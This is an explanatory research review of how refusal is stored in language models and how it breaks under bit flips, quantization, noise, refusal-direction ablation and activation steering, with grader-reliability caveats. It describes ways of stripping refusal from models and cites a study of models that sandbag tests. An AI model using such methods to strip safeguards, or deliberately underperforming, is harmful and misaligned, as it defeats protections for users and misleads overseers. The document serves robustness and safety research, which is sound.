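# How well safety behaviors in language models survive targeted changes to weights and activations

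## How refusal is stored in a model, and what can be changed

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads the text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and repeats the process. Developers train most chat models further to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with a violent crime. Refusal is a safety behavior, meaning a trained tendency that should limit harm. Much of the research on how refusal fails concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Other research keeps the prompt the same and studies what happens when the numbers inside the model change. Failing memory chips or an attacker can change these numbers, and researchers also change them to find out where the model stores refusal.

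### Weights, activations and linear layers

A weight is a number set during training and stored in memory while the model runs. It is the same for every user and request. A fairly small open model has around eight billion weights. An activation is a number the model computes while processing a particular input, so it can change from one input to the next.

Most weights belong to linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of activations, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the products, with a separate set of weights for each output. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, a study of memory faults, write this for a whole passage at once as

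Y = XW,

where each row of X holds the activations for one token and W holds the weights. Suppose the activations 2, −1 and 0.5 enter a layer, and the weights for one of its outputs are 0.5, 1 and 4. The output is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If a fault raises the first weight by 3, the output rises by 2 × 3 = 6. In general a weight error ΔW shifts the output by x·ΔW, where x is the activation which that weight multiplies. The same error can therefore do nothing on one input and a good deal on another.

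A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, stacks dozens of blocks built largely from such layers. Each block has an attention part, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running sum of activations called the residual stream, which later blocks take as input. The model computes its next token from the final state of this stream at the last position. Refusal of a request is therefore a pattern of activations that makes an opening like "I can't help with that" likely. Only the weights persist between requests, and they produce this pattern again when given the right input.

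### How training produces refusal

Refusal begins as ordinary training data. In supervised fine-tuning, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets it out, developers mix everyday requests and good answers with harmful requests and refusals, then adjust the weights θ to minimize

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ].

Here x is the request, y is the target reply, and π is the probability the model gives to each token of that reply. The formula has no term for harm. The model learns to refuse because the target replies to harmful requests are refusals. These often need to make up only about 5% of the data for the model to reply safely to roughly 95% of toxic prompts, a figure the paper takes from 2023 experiments by Bianchi and colleagues. Preference optimization instead uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Reasoning-augmented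 fine-tuning puts a written justification before each decision to answer or refuse.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety training changes a model's weights by subtracting the weights before training from the weights afterwards. Most of the work used a small model trained on an artificial grammar, with checks on two open models from Meta, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. The difference, ΔW, was small and acted almost entirely on unsafe inputs, which it pushed into directions that the original layer hardly used. The researchers then ran the model with weights W + αΔW, where W is the weights before safety training. As α rose from 0 to 1, safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart in activation space. Raising α above 1 made models trained with the weakest method more resistant to jailbreaks without worsening performance on safe inputs.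 Successful jailbreaks produced activations so close to those of safe inputs that ΔW barely affected them.

A small edit that removes refusal from one model may have to target a different place in another model with the same architecture but a different training history. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of eight or nine billion weights to refuse, using plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning with reasoning, and preference optimization on each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 65.5% of one set of harmful requests before any safety training, 34.3% after plain fine-tuning, 6.7% after fine-tuning with reasoning, and 1.2% after preference optimization. Preference optimization needed a differently built dataset, so the comparison is not exact. The parts of the network that mattered most for refusal also changed with the training method. In Llama, a single attention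 head had the largest effect after plain fine-tuning and an MLP had the largest effect after fine-tuning with reasoning, while after preference optimization the effect was spread thinly over many MLPs.

Further training can also unintentionally weaken refusal. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) starts from the known problem that a model fine-tuned for a specialist field often refuses far fewer harmful requests than the original model.

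The behavior that safety training aims for has also changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI method, used for its GPT-5 models, that grades the reply rather than the request. It penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards any help the model can safely give. A model trained this way may respond to a risky request with a partial answer or a safer alternative, without apologizing.

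### Three ways to alter a running model

A perturbation is any change to weights or activations that training did not produce, and it can be persistent or temporary. Faults can also occur in the memory and code around the model.

| What changes | How long the change lasts | Who could normally make it |
|---|---|---|
| A stored weight | In working memory, until the operator reloads the model; in the model file, until someone replaces the file | The operator; anyone who holds a copy of an open model, for that copy; a hardware fault |
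| An activation | One computation, or as long as the altering code keeps running | Whoever runs the model; a passing hardware fault |
| Other memory or code | From one conversation to the next reinstallation | The operator; an intruder who controls the machine; a hardware fault |

A changed weight affects every user whose requests are handled by that copy of the model. Ordinary users of a hosted chatbot cannot access the weights, so much of the security research focuses on hardware. Cosmic radiation and unstable voltage can flip a stored bit by accident. An attacker may be able to flip one deliberately from another program on the same machine, for instance through Rowhammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of memory disturbs neighboring rows.

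A model normally discards its activations after using them. The main exception is a cache of some results from earlier tokens, so an error there can persist for the rest of a conversation. Researchers who steer a model by adding a chosen vector to its activations have to add it again at each step.

The same change can often be made to either weights or activations. In earlier work, some researchers subtracted the refusal direction (a direction in activation space along which refused and answered requests differ) from activations during each run. Others removed it by editing the weights, which made the loss of refusal lasting. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* instead writes the original model's refusal direction into the weights of a fine-tuned copy, to repair the copy without new training.

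The last row of the table is easily overlooked and includes the program that runs the model, any filter that checks its replies, and the scale factors that convert compact stored numbers back into weights. Studies differ in what they count as a weight. Liu and Chen allow faults only in the 8-bit weights of linear layers. They exclude the embedding table (which turns tokens into activations), the normalization parameters and the scale factors, although a fault could reach any of these too. Testing a defense on one of these stores doesn't show whether it works on the others.

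### What one flipped bit can do

How much a bit flip changes a weight depends on the number format. Many models use 16-bit floating point, which *PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) describes as one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the mantissa. The mantissa holds the digits, and the exponent sets the power of two that multiplies them. For example, 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹. The format adds 15 to every exponent before storing it, so this exponent is stored as 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the leading 0 to a 1 raises the stored exponent to 30, which makes the number 1.0 × 2¹⁵, or 32,768. A flip in the mantissa has a much smaller effect. In an example from *PRISONBREAK*, a mantissa flip changes −0.1094 to about −0.117, while an exponent flip changes it to −7,168.

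To save memory, operators often quantize weights, storing them as 8-bit integers from −128 to 127. Multiplying the integer by a scale factor gives the approximate weight. In the usual layout, two's complement, the lower seven bits count for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit counts for −128. If the top bit flips in the number 5, which is stored as 4 + 1, the result is 5 − 128 = −123. A single flip can't change the stored integer by more than 128, so it can't cause a jump like the one from 0.5 to 32,768 that is possible in a 16-bit floating-point weight.

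A change within that 128-step ceiling can still be large. The scale commonly puts a group's largest weight near 127, so a single flip can turn a weight near zero into one of the strongest in its group. The ceiling also doesn't apply to the scale factors. In Liu and Chen's setup, these are 32-bit floating-point numbers, each shared by all the weights that feed one output, so a single bad flip in a scale factor can make all of those weights far too large.

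### Three things "sensitive" can mean

Papers often call a weight, a layer, a token position or a direction in activation space "sensitive" or "critical" for safety. They use these terms for three different findings.

An observer can sometimes read from a model's activations whether a request is harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed formatting that closes the user's turn. Activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the end of the prompt. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, confirmed the split. They took prompts on which two models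 disagreed and tested whether each model's internal harm score predicted its own refusals. Their statistic is 0 for a score that depends only on the text, and about 0.45 for a model's own probability of opening with a refusal. The harm score reached 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply.

The fact that information can be read from a site in a model is fairly weak evidence about what the site does. Mishra and colleagues tested Zhao and colleagues' published monitor on reworded prompts in 15 models. In all 15, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, with no access to any model's internals, ranked harm better than the monitor did. Some of the information read from activations may just reflect the wording of the request.

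A stronger finding is that changing the site changes refusal. Zhao and colleagues show that refusal can be separated from a model's judgment of harm. They gave models harmless instructions, asked whether each instruction could cause harm, and steered the activations. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", although either can cause a refusal when the model is given a plain harmless request. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found separable harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. One jailbreak, which gives the model a persona to play, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Another, which rewrites the request, did roughly the reverse.

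Changing a site can also damage the whole model. Liu and Chen found cases where flipping a single bit left a small model unable to predict ordinary text. Such a model loses its refusals along with its other abilities, so it is of little use to someone who wants harmful advice.

The central question in this field is how far the sites identified by interpretability research overlap with the sites an attacker would choose. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal parts, identifies some sites because harmfulness can be detected there and others because changing them changes refusal. An attacker looks for the site where flipping the fewest bits, or adding the smallest vector, will remove refusal and leave the rest of the model working. If the sites are the same, interpretability research also shows defenders what to protect. If they differ, defenders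 who guard the sites it identifies may leave the ones that are easiest to attack unprotected.

### How researchers measure the result

Utility is a model's performance on ordinary, harmless tasks, and researchers usually measure it as accuracy on a set of questions. Nguyen and colleagues used only 200 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. With that few questions, sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way for a model that gets 60% right. They also counted how often models refused harmless requests that sound alarming. Plain fine-tuning had raised the rate of these refusals from 6.0% to 59.6% in Llama, a loss of utility that a knowledge test would not detect.

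Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a passage of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ),

and a model that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens at every step has a perplexity of k. Liu and Chen treat anything above 100 as catastrophic failure. Perplexity is good at catching a wrecked model. It is nearly blind to lost refusals, since ordinary text contains few requests that call for one.

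Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, as judged by a stated grader. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, note that papers commonly count a request as a success if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, so any reported success rate should include the number of attempts.

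The choice of grader matters even more. The simplest grader searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three models with 50 requests. The average success rate was 68.3% by phrase matching and 26.8% when a language model judged the content of the replies. For attacks that translated the request into a less common language, the two figures were 96.0% and 2.7%. The researchers looked at 50 of these replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The study did not separately check its content judge against human labels, so 26.8% is itself an estimate, but human ratings from other work also suggest that phrase matching overstates success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, collected human ratings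 of 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 (no use to an attacker) to 1. Phrase matching scored replies 0.48 higher than humans did on average, and it tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order. Mishra and colleagues had 135 replies audited that phrase matching had counted as answers to harmful requests, and 13 of them gave harmful help.

Phrase matching can also err in the other direction. One model in that study wrote "As an AI" before answering, and the matcher scored those answers as refusals. Phrase matching also works poorly for models trained on safe completions, because it counts a careful partial answer with no apology as a successful attack. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra accordingly reports on how safely the model completes unsafe requests, and separately on needless refusals.

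Judging the content of responses is better, though judges vary in accuracy. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. The best judge misclassified 5.8% of failed attacks as successful on one dataset and 3.9% on the other. On the harder dataset, which contained no outright refusals, about a third of the attacks that one widely used judge classified as successful had failed according to the human labels.

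In studies that alter weights, a phrase matcher can also score a badly damaged model as a perfect jailbreak, because the model produces noise that contains no refusal phrases. Milder damage can produce false successes too. Coalson and colleagues found in early tests that some altered models repeated "sure" over and over, while others opened by agreeing and then declined. A high success rate after a weight change means little unless the study also judged the content of the replies and checked that the model still worked.

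## Random faults: how often they matter, and why a few do great damage

Accidental faults hit bits regardless of what they store, so random bit flips give a baseline for judging deliberate ones. Liu and Chen measured this baseline in OPT-125M, a small 2022 model from Meta with 125 million weights. In each of 500 trials, they gave every bit of the weights in the model's linear layers a 0.03% chance of flipping, then ran the damaged model on ordinary text. Perplexity rose above 100, their threshold for catastrophic failure, in 26 trials (5.2%), and reached 6,442 in the worst one. Most of the other trials stayed close to normal.

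Each of those trials did a great deal of damage. The linear layers of OPT-125M hold about 85 million weights of 8 bits each, so a trial flipped on average

85,000,000 × 8 × 0.0003 ≈ 204,000 bits.

Roughly one weight in 400 changed. Most outputs in this model are sums of 768 weighted activations, so each of these had an average of nearly two flipped bits among its weights (768 × 8 × 0.0003 ≈ 1.8). Even so, the model stayed below the failure threshold in about 19 of 20 trials.

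The error rate is a stress test, since ordinary software could not run on memory with three wrong bits in every ten thousand. The 5.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often accidents break models in practice. The number of flips per collapse, about 3.9 million across all 500 trials, is more useful. If each collapse came from one bit, a single random flip had roughly a one-in-four-million chance of collapsing the model, and the chance was smaller if some collapses needed several bits together. When Liu and Chen chose the bits deliberately, 2 to 18 flips were enough to push each of eight undefended models past the same threshold.

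They also ran 1,000 random trials on each of four larger models, at the same error rate.

| Model | Average flips per trial | Collapses | Highest perplexity | Random flips per collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 204,000 | 26 of 500 | 6,442 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 226 | 430 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 of 1,000 | 153 | 2.3 billion |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 of 1,000 | 934 | 15.5 billion |
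| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 of 1,000 | 32,500 | 460 million |

The figures in the last column are very rough for the models that collapsed only once or twice. But the gap between the two seven-billion-weight models is too wide to be chance, since one collapsed 34 times as often as the other under almost the same number of flips. All four larger models needed far more flips per collapse than OPT-125M. Among those four, size was a poor predictor of fragility, since Qwen2.5-7B was about as fragile per flip as a model from the same family with a fourteenth of its weights.

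### Why one bit can be enough

Liu and Chen traced some of the OPT-125M collapses to single flips. These flips all hit weights that multiply the same activation channel, which is one position in the list of activations that enters a layer. The surrounding channels mostly carried values between −0.2 and 0.2, while this one reached about 6.

The size of the activation matters because a weight error ΔW shifts a layer's output by x·ΔW. Take a weight error of 0.1. Where the activation is 0.2, the output moves by 0.02. Where the activation is 6, it moves by 0.6, which is 30 times as far. Over a whole passage, the largest shift that the error can cause in this output is

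|ΔW| × max |x|,

where the maximum runs over all the tokens in the passage. A channel with one very large value is therefore a weak point even if it is quiet for most tokens.

The position of the flipped bit matters as well, since the top bit of an 8-bit weight counts for 128 times as much as the lowest. Combined with a 30-fold difference between channels, this means the worst flip in a group of weights shifts the output 128 × 30 = 3,840 times as far as the mildest. Only a small fraction of bits are both high-value and in an outlier channel, which is consistent with collapses being rare.

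Ordinary errors also partly cancel, because some push an output up and others push it down. The typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of errors. A hundred errors of 0.02 with random signs add up to about 0.2, a third the size of the single error of 0.6.

This arithmetic covers one layer. Later layers can shrink or enlarge an error, so the formula alone can't predict which flips will make the model collapse. The traced cases also come from one small model, though tests on larger models give some support. With rotation, a defense that spreads the content of outlier channels over many others, none of the four larger models collapsed in the same 1,000 trials.

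### Outlier channels and super weights

Outlier channels are a normal product of training. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) traces their discovery to Dettmers and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that a few activation dimensions have far larger values than the rest and that compressed models need them intact. In 2024 Sun and colleagues described "massive activations", which stay in the same place whatever the input.

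*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing just one weight, called a super weight, could raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and leave it unable to write coherent text. According to a summary by Apple, where the researchers worked, the super weight produces one enormous activation, which the residual stream carries through the later layers at a constant size, whatever the prompt. This lowers the probability of very common words such as "the" and "of", which would otherwise crowd out words that carry meaning. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did little harm.

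A small fault can do great damage through a large activation in two ways. It can hit a weight that multiplies the activation, which injects a large error, as with the flips that Liu and Chen traced. It can also damage a super weight, which removes a large activation. Yu and colleagues set the super weight to zero, which isn't quite what a memory fault does, but a single flip in a large stored integer can bring it close to zero.

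Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test with published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951 and cut accuracy on a four-choice science test from 60.6% to 27.0%, barely better than guessing. Perplexity rose similarly in the larger OLMo-7B, to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The science test checks which of four given answers the model assigns the highest probability, and a model that can no longer write sensible text may still rank them fairly well. A fault study that relied on multiple-choice accuracy alone would miss much of the damage.

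Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in the relevant layers of five other models, with no measurable effect. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, so size alone evidently doesn't make a weight critical. The test is too limited to support the paper's conclusion that super weights are not universal, because it searched the five models only by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had identified super weights by the activations they produce.

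Random faults seldom hit a super weight. Apple lists one for Llama-2-7B, and even at Liu and Chen's error rate, the chance that a trial flips any of that weight's eight bits is only about 0.24%. *Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) reports a similar unevenness on a broader scale. Across several model families, a small subset of weights has a disproportionate influence on performance, while the vast majority have very little.

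Many of the largest current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. This may dilute the influence of any one weight. In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reports that three of four such models still wrote coherently after he removed their candidate super weights. The fourth, Qwen3-MoE, produced strings of repeated symbols. Wesel suspects that most training methods keep any one weight from becoming indispensable by spreading work evenly over the experts, but he didn't train models to test this. Mixture-of-experts models may still depend on a few whole experts, since *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts play a pivotal role in many open models. But an expert contains many weights, so flipping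 one bit in it is a far milder change than removing it.

### Whether refusal fails first

The random-fault trials measured only perplexity, which barely changes when a model stops refusing harmful requests, so they can't show whether any models that stayed below the perplexity threshold had stopped refusing.

Evidence on refusal comes mostly from experiments with noise, in which researchers add a small random number, usually drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, to every weight or to every activation in part of the model. The random flips above changed just one weight in 400, so the noise results are only a rough guide to the effects of memory faults.

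Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights θ of four chat models along a random direction d, giving

θ + αd.

Peng and colleagues scaled the change d layer by layer, so that α = 0.5 means a change half as large as the weights themselves. Near α = 0 the models refused as before, but further from 0 they abruptly stopped refusing. The researchers call the safe region around the original weights a "safety basin". General ability, by contrast, started to decline as soon as the weights moved, and it fell gradually.

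The refusal curves are based on 80 requests, with refusals identified by phrase matching. Peng and colleagues report that the altered models still wrote fluently where the measured attack success rate was high, so those rates probably don't just reflect gibberish counted as harmful answers. The four models also differed in how far they could be altered before they stopped refusing, although each had refused at least 97% of a larger set of harmful requests when unaltered. A good score on an ordinary refusal test therefore doesn't show that a model can tolerate noise.

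Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that general ability also has a basin in newer models. They tested knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety in models with seven or eight billion weights. Scores stayed flat as the weights moved some distance from their original values, then collapsed. Part of the disagreement with Peng and colleagues may come from the scoring. Chen and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong, and the probability a model assigns to an answer can fall considerably before the answer changes. When they scored the probabilities instead, the decline was smooth.

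Which ability failed first depended on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, safety and basic knowledge survived changes of about the same size, while coding failed at smaller ones. In a Mistral model of similar size, refusal failed first, because the safe region was much smaller than the region in which basic knowledge survived. Larger models also had wider basins, and a Qwen model with half a billion weights had no clear basin at all, so a small model's tolerance is not good evidence of a large one's.

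*Aligned but Fragile* (2026), by Liu, Wu and colleagues, a separate group from Liu and Chen, gives the most detailed figures. It builds on a 2025 report by Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz that noise injection weakens safety guardrails. The table shows some of its results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy is an average over 11 ordinary tasks, and the last three columns show the share of harmful requests that each grader counted as answered. HarmBench and Llama Guard are language models trained to judge content. An activation-noise level of 0.10 means the noise has a tenth of the activations' standard deviation. The weight-noise levels are on the study's own scale.

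| Change | Perplexity | Accuracy | HarmBench | Llama Guard | Phrase matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weight noise, 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, 0.05 | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
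| Activation noise, 0.12 | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |

Refusal weakened under every change, but under noise the model's ability weakened too. The graders also disagreed more as the damage grew. Between activation-noise levels of 0.10 and 0.12, the Llama Guard figure jumped by 25 points while the HarmBench figure fell slightly. This may be because even a grader that judges content can score a badly damaged model's loss of language as a loss of safety. Rounding both the weights and activations of the study's second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, to 4 bits drove perplexity above 3,200. Phrase matching then counted 100% of harmful requests as answered and Llama Guard 72%, while HarmBench counted none.

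The strongest evidence that small, noise-like errors can damage safety more than general ability comes from rounding only the weights to 4 bits, a stronger form of quantization. The share of harmful HarmBench requests that Llama answered rose from 10.7% to 21.0%, while its accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. Qwen2 did not show the same pattern. Its share went from 29.7% to 27.7%, though it had fewer refusals to lose because it already answered more harmful requests before the change.

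The smaller differences in the table should be read with caution. With a test set of about 300 requests, the rise from 10.7% to 14.2% amounts to ten or eleven extra answers. Refusal also varies in undamaged models. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen tested four of them on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token). For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the model refused under some combinations and complied under others. These reversals can cancel out in the average, so they don't explain a doubling of the attack success rate, but researchers who sample only one reply per prompt can easily mistake them for an effect of added noise.

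*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) shows that noise can expose abilities in models that deliberately underperform on tests, by disrupting their tendency to hold back while leaving the abilities usable. Refusal could be fragile in the same way, although the results from Llama and Qwen suggest that this varies from model to model.

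Random noise is also a limited test because it almost never points in the most harmful direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues showed with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. They then searched for the worst direction and moved the weights along it. In all three of their main models, the smallest step they tried destroyed every ability they measured. When they moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights in the direction set by brief fine-tuning on harmful examples, its safety score collapsed quickly, but its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

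## Experiments that change activations

A well-chosen change to a model's activations can come close to removing refusal while leaving everything else intact, which a random change to the model seldom does. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, and found one direction in each model's activation space that controlled refusal. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Much of the later work on steering and refusal tests how far that result holds.

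### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a vector r. They computed many such vectors and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions without changing much else.

Removing a direction from an activation vector is a projection. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. The dot product r̂·x (multiply matching entries, then add) measures how much of the activation vector x lies along r̂, and ablation subtracts that part:

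x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂.

For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), their dot product is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so the part to subtract is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). This leaves x′ = (3.2, −2.4). The dot product of r̂ and x′ is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, so x′ has no component along r̂.

Steering instead adds the same vector whatever the input:

x′ = x + αr,

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from refusal. Ablation adapts to the input. If an activation has little along r̂ to begin with, ablation barely changes it, which helps explain why it can do less damage to ordinary answers.

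Before any change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues then ablated the refusal direction and graded the replies by phrase matching and with a model trained to recognize harmful content. By both measures, the safeguards largely failed. Adding the direction caused refusals on a set of 100 harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

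The models lost little general ability. In 11 of the 13 models, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original score. Scores fell on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. This drop may be part of the same change in behavior, because its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models learn to refuse.

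A second test suggests that the direction isn't the only source of refusal. The altered Llama-2 70B answered 62.9% of 159 harmful requests without its default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) and 4.4% with it. Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% without the prompt and 22.6% with it, while Qwen 7B answered between 74% and 80% either way. Written instructions could therefore restore most of the refusals that ablation had removed from the Llama-2 models. Further tests led the researchers to doubt that the wording of the system prompt was the whole explanation.

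They call the paper an "existence proof" and leave open what the direction represents. It could represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. Zhao and colleagues later identified separate directions for harm and refusal.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They looked for whole cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone is the set of all sums

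λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where the vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to each other. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8).

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. In higher-dimensional cones, more of these directions had little effect on refusal, and their share grew faster with dimension in small models. The evidence for the five-dimensional cones is therefore weaker than for the two-dimensional ones.

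Many directions could still act through one mechanism. Ablating one direction doesn't immediately change the component along another at right angles to it. In the example above, the part of x along (0.8, −0.6) is 4 both before and after ablating (0.6, 0.8). But later layers compute from the whole vector, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction weakened another at right angles to it in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, under which ablating either direction must leave the other equally strong at every layer they track. Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still weakened refusal more than random directions did, though each new one was less effective than the last. In a Gemma model with two billion weights, ablating several of them together worked better than ablating one, which suggests partly separate mechanisms.

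Optimization can also find directions that affect behavior when someone manipulates them but play no part in normal use. To check for this, the researchers searched for prompts that would suppress one of the independent directions and found some, so at least that direction responds to text alone. All the searches used the same target replies and may have missed other kinds of mechanisms.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extended the study of refusal from harmful requests to eleven categories of requests that models refuse. These include incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that it refuses by mistake. They computed a direction for each category in three models with seven to nine billion weights. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two of these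 directions (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but close to 0 for some pairs.

Despite these differences, steering along nearly any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. The test set was built so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. After steering, Gemma 2 refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control. The directions had little room to differ at rates this close to 100%, although the paper reports the same trade-off at lower steering strengths. In Qwen, however, steering along the direction for incomplete questions left the two rates almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

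The style of the refusal did vary with the direction. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made the model say it isn't human, while directions from safety datasets made it talk about harm and illegality.

Ablation separated the categories much more clearly. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts, pooled across categories, that each model stopped refusing.

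| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Median single category | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all eleven categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A direction from one category usually had little effect on the pool as a whole, while a direction from the mixture had a broad effect. The researchers attributed this to overlap in the features of different kinds of refusal. Using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, they found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few. They present the interventions as evidence that these directions are relevant to refusal, but do not claim that refusal normally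 depends on them.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to count the dimensions of refusal. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both cause and suppress a behavior, with further directions adding little. They counted an intervention as a success only if the reply also stayed coherent. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

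Ablating one direction was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests in both models. The second kind of refusal, called refusal in general contexts, came from harmless questions paired with an instruction to refuse everything. Ablating even five directions didn't suppress these refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it changed refusals but made many replies incoherent. The directions for refusals of harmful requests had little effect on this second kind.

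### How one direction can be enough when there are several

A toy model can produce all of these seemingly contradictory results. In this model, a network adds up signals from several directions and refuses whenever the total exceeds 1.

Arditi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that removing one direction is enough to stop a model from refusing, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that different directions can each have this effect. Both findings can hold if refusal depends on the combined signal. For example, if a harmful request produces signals of 0.8 and 0.6 in two directions, the model might refuse at the total of 1.4 but answer when either signal is removed, because the remaining 0.6 or 0.8 is too weak to trigger refusal.

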